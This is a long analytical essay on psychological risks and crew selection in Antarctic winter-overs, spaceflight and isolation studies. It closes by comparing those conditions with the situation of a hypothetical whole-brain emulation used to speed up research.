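More official information is available about SANAE IV, a South African base about 170 km from the edge of the ice shelf, where nine people were to spend the winter of 2025. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica* describes a fairly thorough selection process. Every candidate was independently given a psychometric assessment to see whether they could cope with isolation and live with others in a confined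 space. The department also looked into their medical history and past relationships with other people, and the chosen team trained together before departure.

On 27 February 2025 the department received a report that one member of the team had assaulted another. The news became public in mid-March, when South Africa's *Sunday Times* described an email from the base warning of "deeply disturbing behaviour" and an "environment of fear". According to SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base* (2025), the reports also alleged a threat to kill.

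A government spokesperson confirmed to the BBC that "there was an assault" (*Scientists at Antarctic base rocked by alleged assault*). The spokesperson said it followed a dispute over a weather-dependent task for which the team leader wanted to change the schedule. The department said it was also investigating an allegation of sexual harassment, but that reports of sexual assault were incorrect. The accused man had agreed to another psychological evaluation, expressed remorse and apologised in writing. Professionals were mediating remotely almost every day. *SA-Antarctica saga* (Modise, 2025) described the man as still under investigation on 25 March.

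The main dispute is over what the department knew and when. It maintained that all was in order when the supply ship sailed on 1 February. The person who wrote the email claimed that people had raised concerns about the man while the ship could still take him home, according to Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025). If this is right, there was still a chance to prevent the assault after the psychometric assessment, because somebody had already seen worrying behaviour at the base, which is better evidence than any test.

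The department's account of its policy is also hard to reconcile with its actions. It said that it had zero tolerance for misconduct and would have replaced anyone immediately if an incident had required it. Yet after a reported assault, it kept the team together, including both men, and relied on counselling. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* says that the authorities had decided against evacuating anyone and that the next supply ship was due in December.

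Evacuation would have been difficult but perhaps possible. The BBC's sources said that South Africa had access to a suitable ship and aircraft. In July 2026, a team evacuated a patient from the American station at McMurdo in winter conditions that officials called dangerous, according to ABC News' *American evacuated from US Antarctic base for emergency medical treatment* (2026), but that was a medical emergency at a much larger station. A programme has to decide before the winter whether it would take such a risk to separate an accused person from the alleged victim.

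Harassment has been widespread in the American Antarctic programme, so it is harder to attribute to one unsuitable person than a single assault would be. In 2022 NSF published a report it had commissioned on sexual harassment and assault in Antarctica. In the accompanying survey, 59 per cent of women said they had experienced harassment or assault there, and 72 per cent considered such behaviour a problem in the programme.

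The survey was voluntary, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it. The 59 per cent also combines experiences that differ greatly in seriousness. Even so, the figure is much too high to attribute to a few disturbed people whom psychiatric screening missed. Women said employers dismissed or played down their complaints, and victims feared losing their jobs or their chance of another contract. Responsibility was also divided between NSF and the employers.

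Selection could still help, for example by checking references and excluding people with a history of harassment, but only if somebody recorded the earlier complaints. Programmes that favour returning crew members face the same problem. If victims keep quiet or managers ignore them, a harasser will have a clean record and look like an excellent candidate for the next year.

### Why so little is on record

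Serving astronauts have good reason to conceal psychological problems, because the flight surgeon they usually confide in also has a say in whether they are fit to fly. McPhee and Charles report that some have been reluctant to disclose information that might threaten their flight status, and that applicants may hide a family history of mental illness or a past trauma.

In an early example, the three Skylab crewmen agreed not to tell the ground that Pogue had vomited at the start of the mission. They had forgotten that a recorder was running. Controllers read the transcript, and Alan Shepard, the head of the astronaut office, reprimanded the crew over the radio. Astronauts who would hide space sickness, which is common and passes in a few days, would presumably be even more likely to hide depression.

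Confidentiality is another obstacle, and a legitimate one. Only seven American astronauts lived on Mir, and their names are public. If NASA published details of the two psychiatric events it recorded among them, readers could probably work out who was involved. Withholding those details protects the astronauts' privacy, but it also means outsiders cannot tell what happened or whether the selection tests gave any warning.

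Agencies also protect their reputations. NASA's early ban on collecting performance data was an extreme case, but NASA remained cautious. In a 1987 passage that Vakoch reprints, the psychologist Philip Harris complained that NASA had been open about its medical findings but hesitant to study or release information about how its people fared psychologically and socially. In the SANAE IV case, the first detailed public statement came only after a newspaper had obtained the email.

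Some of the published rates are wrong. The Institute of Medicine and McPhee and Charles both report 34 behavioural symptoms, mostly anxiety and annoyance, in 4,443 person-days of shuttle flight. That is nearly three symptoms per person-year, but McPhee and Charles invert the rate and give one symptom every 2.86 person-years. For Mir, the Institute of Medicine gives a yearly rate of 0.77 per cent, but two events among seven people who each stayed for months is about 0.77 per person-year, a hundred times as high.

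The corrected rate is higher for the shuttle than for Mir, the opposite of what one would expect if long flights are harder. The Institute of Medicine suggests that Mir's astronauts may have been more experienced, and notes that doctors may have counted different things. It also warns that astronauts' reluctance to report symptoms may make the figures too low.

Secrecy can also lead to exaggeration. There are so few reliable accounts that a dramatic story such as the Skylab strike can circulate for decades. The *New York Times* was still repeating it in Pogue's obituary in 2014. The known cases therefore probably leave out much ordinary unhappiness, and some famous incidents probably look worse than they were.

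### How rare are serious failures?

Hundreds of people have flown in space and thousands have wintered in Antarctica, and very few have failed badly, which is the best reply to all these stories. The Institute of Medicine wrote in 2001 that behavioural problems had not caused any recent American or Russian mission to fail. Astronauts had suffered from anxiety, anger and depression, but as far as anyone knew they had all done their jobs. McPhee and Charles found no behavioural emergencies, meaning incapacitating breakdowns that severely affect the mission, on any American flight up to 2009.

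Some crews have also done well in very hard conditions, though their successes attract much less attention than violence does. The Institute of Medicine describes two hand-picked six-man teams that each spent 100 days travelling around a glacier basin in Antarctica. The men recorded their moods twice a week. There was some tension, but it stayed within normal limits, and both teams completed the journey.

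Selection probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because agencies have never sent a comparable group of unselected people. Selected crews also benefit from training, support from home and a strong wish to be chosen again.

A low rate of problems is less reassuring when a mission is long. McPhee and Charles report 24 cases of anxiety and four people with signs of depression in about 29 person-years of NASA flight. They also quote an estimate that anxiety or depression would cause an emergency only once in roughly 3,000 to 11,000 person-years. That rate is too low to have been measured directly. Even if there were no emergencies in those 29 person-years, the true rate could be as high as about one in ten person-years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

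Studies of spaceflight analogues have found behavioural problems, some much milder than an emergency, in 3 to 13 per cent of people per year. Suppose six people spend three years going to Mars and back, and each faces this risk independently every year. The chance that at least one has such a problem is then about 42 per cent at the lower rate and 92 per cent at the higher one.

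## How much depends on time, autonomy and the rest of the crew?

Selectors assess people individually, before the mission begins. Personality and background left most of the differences among winter-overs unexplained, and the Skylab 4 crew did much better once controllers relaxed the timetable. To find out what else matters, researchers have followed whole crews through a mission and, less often, deliberately changed a crew's conditions.

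### One crew over ten months

Cantisani and colleagues followed one winter crew at Concordia. The twelve members had all passed medical and psychological screening. They wore small sensors on their chests for two weeks at a time in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the sensors recorded when two people came face to face within about 1.5 metres. The crew answered questionnaires at the end of each two-week period. After the first, two members left for medical reasons and two newcomers replaced them.

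Loneliness, suspicion and conflict rose over the winter, while cohesion and people's ratings of their own performance fell.

| Measure | Scale | Average change per round | Change over the winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | +2.4 | +7 |
| Feeling watched or talked about | 16 to 80 | +1.4 | +4 |
| Believing that others intend harm | 16 to 80 | +2.4 | +7 |
| Cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 | −1.3 |
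| Conflict | 1 to 5 | +0.35 | +1.1 |
| Own performance | 1 to 5 | −0.24 | −0.7 |

The last column shows the researchers' estimates multiplied by three, assuming that each estimate describes the change from one round to the next. If so, cohesion fell by nearly a third of the scale's range, a large drop for people who had chosen to be there.

The evidence on suspicion is weaker than the rest. A standard test on the people who answered every round showed no significant change in either kind of suspicion, though a model that used every available answer showed a rise in both. The researchers also saw on their graphs that people felt more watched in month 6 than in month 3, and tested that rise separately. They report a probability of 0.03 that chance alone would produce such a rise, but this must come from a one-sided test, because the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The average score in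 month 6 was 22, on a scale that starts at 16, so most of the crew were at worst mildly suspicious.

One person scored above 40, which counts as severe, on both kinds of suspicion. Cantisani and colleagues doubted these answers because they thought someone that paranoid could hardly have functioned in the crew. That reasoning is slightly questionable, since the study was examining whether crew members get into trouble. But the rise between months 3 and 6 was still significant by their test when they left this person out.

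In rounds when crew members had more contact than usual for them, they tended to report more suspicion and conflict, less cohesion and worse performance. A sensor counts an argument, a friendly chat and two people repairing a generator all as contact. Perhaps contact wore people down, or perhaps unhappy people sought out company and found it unsatisfying.

It isn't clear whether contact rose or fell over the winter. Cantisani and colleagues report in their results that daily contact fell between months 1 and 9, but write in their discussion that it tended to rise. The sensors recorded no contact on about 40 per cent of the days when a person should have been wearing one. The station doctor noticed that some people took their sensors off deliberately, sometimes when they were withdrawing from the others, so the data may be least reliable for the people of most interest.

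French and Italian crew members also spent more time with their compatriots, especially by month 9. Language is an obvious reason, but shared jobs may have contributed too.

The study followed a single crew, and only 9 to 12 people answered each questionnaire. The results show that a screened crew can deteriorate in this way, but not how often crews do. Cantisani and colleagues cite research on three South Pole crews whose social networks and moods developed quite differently.

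### Hibernation and the third quarter

Two earlier Concordia crews showed a different pattern. In *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) asked 27 people every month about their mood and how they coped with problems. The questions covered four ways of coping: tackling the problem, relaxing or doing something else, avoiding the problem, and taking comfort in the thought that worse things happen. In midwinter, the crews used all four less. The researchers had expected them to tackle fewer problems but avoid more. The crews also had fewer positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, but no more negative ones.

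Sandal and colleagues suggest that the crews had entered a kind of psychological hibernation, in which people become indifferent or emotionally flat to cope with stress. The researchers acknowledge that crew members may instead have been reluctant to admit distress. The crews may also have had fewer problems to deal with in midwinter, or have grown tired of the questionnaire. Positive feelings recovered towards the end of the stay, which boredom with the questions would not explain, but active problem solving hardly recovered.

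The low point came in the third quarter of the stay, as many psychologists would have expected. According to the third-quarter hypothesis, morale slumps just after the midpoint of a mission because people realise that they are only halfway through. If so, the slump should come at the same relative point whether a mission lasts six weeks or a year. Concordia is a poor place to test this, because the third quarter there is also midwinter.

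Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars that ended in 2011, kept six men from Russia, Europe and China in a sealed habitat in Moscow for 520 days, without the winter that polar crews go through. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) found no third-quarter effect on any measure in weekly tests of the men. Depression scores were higher in the second half, but mostly because of one man. Sandal and colleagues cite another study of the same crew in which the men wanted less stimulation around the third quarter, so whether the effect appears may depend on what researchers measure.

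Some of the evidence for the third-quarter phenomenon is weaker than it looks. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms*, a study of Chinese sailors, treats a rise and fall in symptoms among more than 70 per cent of the men as a case of the phenomenon, but the symptoms peaked around the middle of the voyage rather than in the third quarter.

How long people expect to be isolated probably does matter. *Human social isolation and stress* (Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies of people in settings ranging from submarines to home quarantine. Stress was higher when isolation lasted longer and when people expected it to last longer. This gives some support to the idea behind the third-quarter hypothesis, that people respond to how much time they think is left. It doesn't show that everyone slumps on the same schedule, so a station leader would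 be unwise to relax just because the third quarter had passed.

### Crews that run their own day

Autonomy is the degree to which a crew decides for itself, without direction from the ground or headquarters. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers gave crews more autonomy in several simulated missions, some of them undersea. The crews' moods were better when they had more autonomy, as one would expect from research on ordinary workplaces, though the people in mission control may have liked it less.

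More recent experiments have used NASA's HERA habitat, where crews of four stay for 45 days. Marquez, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied crews under no, limited and high autonomy during the habitat's sixth campaign in *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling*. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* reports that the campaign had 16 crew members in four missions and describes a test of software meant to help them plan.

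In a second presentation, *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling*, Marquez (2025) reported that the crews scheduled one in four of their flexible activities themselves. She took this as a sign that crews would adopt self-scheduling without prompting. They presumably left the rest to the planners, so they may have wanted some control over the day without organising all of it. In the seventh campaign, NASA required crews to plan eight days, almost a fifth of the mission, up from four.

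Over the 520 days of Mars-500, the six men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another. Conflicts with the controllers peaked around the simulated landing on Mars. Basner and colleagues think that more autonomy might reduce such conflicts, and that controllers should take a larger part in training before the mission. Both suggestions are sensible, but two of the men reported 85 per cent of the conflicts, so the totals are a weak guide to crews in general.

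Autonomy also carries a risk. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* describes a "detachment" in which a crew that has grown used to independence may start to resist advice from the ground. Such a crew might report high morale while making worse decisions, so researchers who measure only mood could miss the problem.

### Delayed messages

A crew near Mars would need autonomy whether or not it was good for them, because a message could take up to 22 minutes to arrive. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 80 specialists on the ground may be available during the day to help a crew in orbit. When something unexpected breaks, these specialists do nearly all the creative problem solving. A Mars crew would have to do it themselves, and they would have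 no contact at all for nearly two weeks at a time when the Sun blocked the signal.

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a NASA experiment in which three astronauts on the station and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks together, six with normal communication and four with a delay of 50 seconds each way. NASA's mission operations staff had suggested 50 seconds because it would not endanger the station. After each task, the participants rated their performance and commented on their stress and the support they had received.

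*Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025), a summary of this and later research, reports that delays of 50 seconds or more harmed well-being, cohesion and performance. The station experiment had the advantage of testing real astronauts, but the delayed tasks were different from the undelayed ones. For example, the crew replaced life-support equipment without a delay and maintained a spacesuit with one. With only ten tasks, it is difficult to separate the effect of the delay from the difficulty of the work. The astronauts also said the study included too few tasks.

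In another HERA experiment, participants in a university laboratory played mission control for the crew in the habitat, with varying communication delays. Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026) reports that delays disrupted "collective attention", when people with different expertise focus on the same issue at the same time. The researchers recommend simpler messages, more practice and shared leadership. They then used a computer model to simulate a larger sample, which can help to explore an idea but doesn't add evidence that real teams behave this way.

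Parisi and colleagues found 22 suitable papers on communication delay, which reported 32 experiments or parts of experiments. Twenty-eight of the 32 used delays like those on the way to Mars, and only one used a delay typical of the Moon. Four papers examined how people solve problems together under a Mars-like delay, and all four used five minutes. None tested a delay of 22 minutes, at which a question and its answer would take 44 minutes.

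Most long simulations also change too much at once to isolate the effect of delay. In HERA's sixth campaign the delay increased during each mission, so crews faced the longest delays when they had been inside longest. *Human Factors and Behavioral Performance Exploration Measures in Human Exploration Research Analog* (Bell, Dev and colleagues, 2023) compared HERA crews with a crew of six who spent 240 days in a Moscow habitat. As time went on, the Moscow crew felt less emotionally supported and less safe speaking up, and showed slight signs of rising stress. But this was one crew, and the organisers had also kept them awake for 36 hours on three occasions.

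The latest long simulation, the second mission of NASA's CHAPEA programme, ended on 31 October 2026. Four volunteers had spent 378 days in a 1,700-square-foot habitat in Houston (Adkison, 2026, *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston*). They had no windows and no real-time calls with family or friends (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). All four finished, so people can evidently tolerate a year without a live conversation with anyone outside. NASA would need a similar crew with live calls to learn how the lack of them affected this one.

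### Why good people can make a bad crew

Crew members who each get on with most people may still not get on with each other. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the crew, from 6 pairs among four people to 15 among six and 66 among twelve. If each pair had a 2 per cent chance of a serious falling-out, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 11 per cent in a crew of four, 26 per cent in a crew of six and 74 per cent in a crew of twelve. The 2 per cent is invented, and quarrels are not independent, but the calculation shows why a selector can be right about every individual and still send a crew with a feud in it. In a larger crew, however, two people who dislike each other can more easily keep apart.

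Crews at the same station differ considerably. *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* (Nicolas, Martinent and colleagues, 2020) covers 140 people from 14 missions to five French-run or jointly run stations. At Crozet, a sub-Antarctic island base, average cohesion was 4.5 in one year and 3.3 in the next, apparently on a six-point scale. The place hadn't changed, so the drop was probably due to the people or events of that year. But only four people took part in the second year, so a few discontented volunteers could have produced the lower figure.

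Selectors know less than they would like about which mixtures of personalities work. The earlier evidence on traits gives some reason to avoid hostile people in any crew, but it doesn't show whether a crew needs, for example, one sociable person for every two quiet ones. In Mars-500, the rest of the crew named two men most often as the people they talked to. These two were also the only crew members who showed no distress and no disturbance in sleep or behaviour. A crew may need one or two such people to stay united, or people who are coping well may simply be better company.

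Compatibility can depend on things that no personality test covers. One of the Mars-500 men drifted into a day of about 25 hours, and another began taking long daytime naps. For about a fifth of the mission, one or the other was awake while the rest of the crew slept, or asleep while they were awake. Neither habit would be a problem for someone living alone, but both men missed time with the crew and might have been half asleep for a task scheduled during the day.

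Skills restrict the choice further. A crew that cannot ask 80 specialists for help needs a wide range of expertise among four or six people, preferably including somebody who can take over if the doctor falls ill. A selector who needs a surgeon who can also repair a water pump will have few candidates to choose from when judging compatibility. On leadership, Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues (2025), in *Leading the Crew to Mars*, note that past missions have mostly assumed a hierarchy, whereas the Michigan State researchers favour letting the best-placed person take charge.

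Mixed nationality has no consistent effect. The Concordia crew split into French and Italian groups, and organisers blamed cultural differences for much of the trouble in SFINCSS-99, the earlier Moscow isolation study in which two men fought. But the Mars-500 crew, who were equally international and stayed at the same institute, had few conflicts with one another. Basner and colleagues point out that the Mars-500 crew had trained together, while the three SFINCSS-99 groups did not know each other beforehand. A crew with two large national blocs may also be more likely to split than one with several small minorities, but nobody has tested this properly.

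There is even less evidence on mixing men and women. The Moscow crew whose sense of support declined over 240 days had three men and three women, but no all-male or all-female crew did the same mission for comparison. Bad behaviour towards women is well documented. *Living on the edge* (Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of women in the Australian programme in which 63 per cent had received inappropriate or sexual remarks. Sending only men in response would penalise women for how others treated them.

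Individual differences still matter a great deal. Stable differences among the Mars-500 men accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in their answers about mood, stress and fatigue over the mission. The traits in the American Antarctic study explained at most 17 per cent of the variance in their outcomes. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people may differ reliably in how they cope with confinement in ways that existing tests don't detect. The differences also appeared early, so a few weeks of confinement might reveal more than a questionnaire.

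Some of that 55 per cent may reflect candour. Before the mission, the man who reported the most distress had scored lowest on a test of how far people present themselves in a flattering light. Three of the others reported no symptoms of depression, including poor sleep, in any of 74 weeks. They may have been exceptionally content, or they may have left out symptoms to give the answers they thought were expected of a cosmonaut.

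### Training, calls home and monitoring

Space agencies train astronauts extensively in teamwork and self-management, but Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe such training for people in analogue settings as underdeveloped or absent. They interviewed 24 people who had taken part in polar expeditions, Antarctic winters and simulated missions, and concluded that more specific preparation would help and should include families and ground staff. Such interviews are good at revealing what people felt unprepared for, but they cannot show that training would have changed how anyone behaved.

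Both crews studied by Sandal and colleagues had two days of psychological training before they left, covering self-reflection, team building and communication. The training did not prevent the midwinter low, though the low might have been worse without it. The contrast between Mars-500 and SFINCSS-99 gives more reason to think joint training helps, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

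Van Puyvelde and colleagues also cite findings that could guide a leader during a mission. Bad relationships that form early tend to last. Conflict on one day predicts strain on the next, and strain predicts conflict, particularly when the workload is heavy. After an argument, a leader might therefore do more good by cutting the next day's work than by arranging a discussion.

HERA crews have separate private conferences each week with a psychologist, a doctor and their families, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, which covers 64 people in HERA and its Moscow counterpart. Tonon and colleagues found that a lack of social contact and support was associated with stress in nearly every kind of isolation. The calls probably help, but every HERA crew gets them, so nobody can compare crews with and without them. People under stress may also feel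 less supported however many calls they have.

Planners need to address boredom as well as loneliness. The Mars-500 men rated their workload lower after the first quarter and became increasingly sedentary. Concordia had little entertainment, and Sandal and colleagues' crews had no internet. A crew can easily pack films, games and exercise equipment, but work that still seems worth doing in the eighth month is harder to supply. To help with sleep, crews could try lamps with extra blue light. Sandal and colleagues cite research suggesting that these may keep people's body clocks on time through the polar night.

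The evidence is clearest for monitoring, at least as a way to spot problems. Every week the Mars-500 men took a three-minute test in which they pressed a button as soon as a light appeared. One man, who had developed lasting insomnia, produced 64 per cent of the crew's missed or very slow responses. An agency could use such a test to keep somebody that tired away from a docking manoeuvre, even if he said he felt fine.

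Researchers can also monitor people without asking them anything. Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023), in *The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, analysed Russian cosmonauts' conversations with the ground and found that the pattern changed with workload and stress. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that taking off a sensor might be a warning sign. They may be right, but a crew who knew that controllers looked for such signs would have one more reason to resent the controllers. Monitoring also helps only if somebody can act on the results.

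### Separating one safeguard from another

Selection is one of several safeguards, along with training, a reasonable workload, some control over the day, contact with home and early notice of trouble. Agencies sensibly use many of these together, so when a crew does well, nobody can tell whether the selectors chose good people or the support team kept ordinary people going. A well-chosen crew can also do badly because of a bad schedule, which makes the selection look poor.

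Researchers could separate these effects by assigning crews at random to different conditions, but they would need many crews. Twelve people who spend a winter together influence one another, so for a question about crews they count as roughly one observation. Suppose one training course improved average crew cohesion by a standard deviation more than another, which would be a very large effect. A programme would need about 17 crews on each course to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference half that size, it would need about 64 on each. HERA's sixth campaign had four crews. Concordia has one crew each winter, so even the smaller trial would take 34 years there.

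## How would an emulated mind's situation differ from a crew member's?

People who select Antarctic crews know roughly what the coming winter will be like, because earlier crews have spent winters there. Nobody has lived as an emulation, so anyone choosing a template would have to work out the likely conditions from what people want emulations to do and what the technology might allow.

### Running researchers faster

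*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who presented it in May 2023 at an Oxfordshire workshop of about thirty researchers. The organisers' report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), explains that the researchers met because many people had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Emulation could help only if powerful AI did not arrive almost immediately and a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation without creating new dangers.

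Dalrymple wanted to scan the brain with expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue in a gel until light microscopes can make out its synapses. The dialogue works through the cost:

1. A human brain has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swollen elevenfold in every direction, it would fill about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope would need about 6 million years to cover that volume.
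3. To finish in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

X-ray scanning might cost only $3 billion, but it would struggle to distinguish the many proteins that Dalrymple thought the scan had to record.

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether faster researchers would be enough. One thought that a community of alignment researchers could solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Emulations running 100 times faster would need one year of outside time. Another reader guessed that after a hundred years, researchers with ordinary minds would settle on a plausible but wrong answer and get everyone killed. If the second reader is right, the project would need better judgement as well as more time, and the choice of template would matter even more.

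A faithful emulation would start with its template's values, and some people who pass selection for polar crews go on to assault or harass their colleagues. The emulation's values could also change later. At a Foresight Institute workshop in May 2024, Maria Avramidou used evolutionary theory to ask how the values of emulations might drift over time. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) calls emulation "a theoretical construct" but also reports a working group's view that it could produce superhuman minds that were "aligned by default". That view is too optimistic given these risks.

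### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In mice and humans, they have mapped pieces of about a cubic millimetre. The human piece is less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so modellers often have to guess how the mapped cells behave. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

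Some brain-mapping costs are falling quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the map by hand would cost $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

Learning is a harder problem. A brain changes the strength of its synapses as it learns, and most emulation research leaves this out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, describes the most advanced simulation of a whole animal, a model of *C. elegans* that moves much like a worm but cannot learn and does not represent any particular worm. A human emulation that could not learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Dalrymple wrote in the comments on the dialogue that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be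 unable to learn or form memories. He added that he did not think even an emulation that could learn would save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

The memo quotes an estimate by Max Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He called this optimistic and said it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. AI agents have begun to do some alignment research, so much of the work meant for emulated researchers might be done before they arrive.

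### What a speed-up does to time

The table shows how long some ordinary waits would feel to a fast emulation.

| Outside time | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26-second reply | 2 minutes | 43 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1-hour reply | 5 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Weekend, Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 13 days | 8.6 months | 7 years |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |

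A crew near Mars would wait up to about 44 minutes for an answer from Earth. To an emulation running at 100 times human speed, a reply that took 26 seconds would feel about as slow. Few people can read a technical question, think about it and type a useful answer in 26 seconds, so an emulation that relied on human colleagues would usually seem to wait much longer than a Mars crew, even if they were in the next room.

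If the staff went home for the weekend and left the emulation running at 100 times human speed, it would spend about as long without them as a Concordia crew spends cut off in winter. At 1,000 times human speed, it would go through 437 days, the length of the longest spaceflight so far (Valeri Polyakov's on Mir), in under 11 hours.

Conversation would be difficult too. At a speed-up of 100, a ten-minute phone call from a relative would last nearly 17 hours for the emulation, with each word too drawn out to recognize. It could exchange written messages or recordings, or its operators could slow it down for the call. A Mars crew has no equivalent to slowing down, because its communication delay depends on distance and the speed of light.

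Speed-ups of 100 and 1,000 are assumptions and may be very optimistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that early emulations could run at up to about 5 times the speed of a brain. The model would have to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time, and all the chips would have to finish each step before any could start the next. At a speed-up of 5, each step could take 20 microseconds. Calculation would take about 11 of those, leaving about 9 for passing signals between chips. At 10, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is less time than the calculation needs. At 100, each step would have to finish within one microsecond, about the time a single message takes to cross the network and return.

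The memo's author worked out these rough figures with help from an AI model, and a different kind of computer could change them. But existing simulations are much slower still. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time, so a second of brain activity took two minutes to simulate.

A low speed-up would make waiting easier, but the job could still be long. At five times normal speed, a weekend alone would feel like two weeks, which plenty of people have endured. A one-year project would still feel like five years.

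### The two situations compared

| | Astronaut or winter-over | Emulated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Usually months, with a planned end | Whatever the operators choose, possibly decades |
| **Company** | A small, fixed crew | Nobody, other emulations, or copies of itself |
| **Body and senses** | Their own body in dull or cramped surroundings | Whatever the operators simulate |
| **Rescue and return** | Help may be months away, but most people go home | Help may be quick, but the original body is gone |
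| **Pausing and restoring** | Impossible | Possible, though restoring an earlier state loses later memories |
| **Errors in the copy** | None | Could change memory, mood or personality |
| **Power to switch it off** | Nobody has it | Operators, or anyone who controls the computer |

The biggest difference in the emulation's favour is that its operators could pause it. If they did so whenever it was waiting for an answer, the answer would seem to arrive at once. They could also pause it every night and weekend, so that it never spent a subjective month without human contact. But the point of the proposal is speed, so a project racing against AI would be tempted to keep the emulation running.

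Operators could also save an emulation after a good night's sleep, let it work for a subjective week, then restore the saved state and repeat. A long mission would never wear it out, because it would start each week from the same rested state. It would also forget everything it had discovered during the week and have only its notes to work from. This might suit a self-contained calculation but would be a poor way to develop a new theory over several years. Crew selection offers no guidance on the moral question of whether this harms the mind that loses the week.

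Rescuers could reach a distressed emulation without an aircraft or a break in the weather, but they would first have to notice its distress. At a speed-up of 100, an emulation that became distressed just after the staff left would experience more than a month of distress before they returned 8 hours later. An astronaut who has had enough can look forward to going home, but present scanning methods would leave an emulation with no living body to go back to. Its family might still be alive, but at a high speed-up they would hardly seem to move.

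### Alone or in a crowd

Emulations don't have to be lonely. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines whole societies of them, mostly living in a few dense cities. He summarised the book at the 2023 workshop. According to Foresight Institute's report of the talk, most emulations would be copies of the most productive humans. They would run much faster than people and work long hours for subsistence wages. They would have beautiful bodies in virtual reality, without hunger, disease or pain.

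In such a city, an emulation's colleagues and friends would run at its own speed and answer immediately, and only biological humans would be distant. Its social problems would be closer to those of a demanding office than those of a polar station, so a selector might reasonably prefer an ambitious, sociable person to somebody who wants little from others. An emulation would be isolated only if the project's designers chose to isolate it.

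Isolation might be expensive for an emulation project to avoid, at least at first. Hanson's forecast applies supply and demand to cheap emulations, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each early emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, costing roughly $40,000 an hour. Giving an emulation one companion would double the cost. On the memo's figures, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. A project with that much hardware could easily assemble the equivalent of a polar crew, but one with money for only a single emulation would have to decide whether to run it alone.

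A project that used copies of one person would need only one scan, but the copies would cost as much to run as different people. They would start with the same memories and sense of humour, and might understand each other unusually well. They would also have the same blind spots and could all become discouraged at about the same time, whereas a station crew benefits when one person stays calm while another loses their temper. Nobody has ever lived among exact copies of themselves, so we cannot tell from studies of crew compatibility whether people would find it comforting or unbearable.

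### Whether a mind needs a body

A template's brain has spent its whole life connected to a body. Zanichelli and colleagues count embodiment among the core capabilities brain emulation requires. The emulation has to control some kind of movement or speech and receive light, sound and chemical signals such as hormones. It is an open question how good these inputs and outputs must be to keep a person well.

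One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* argued that an upload would need "some kind of illusion of a body" and a comprehensible, stimulating world to stay sane or even communicate. This would require simulating a lot of biology outside the brain, which may differ between people, and some of the physics of the surroundings. Another commenter thought this was overstated, because people with severe injuries may be unable to move or feel almost any of their body and, though unhappy about it, can stay sane and communicate.

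The first commenter accepted part of the objection and replied that the emulation might need only a convincing head. But few people are completely locked in with no rich sensory experience, and nobody is quite sure what life is like for them. Vision and hearing would also be hard to provide, although tracing the nerves back to the sensory cells might help.

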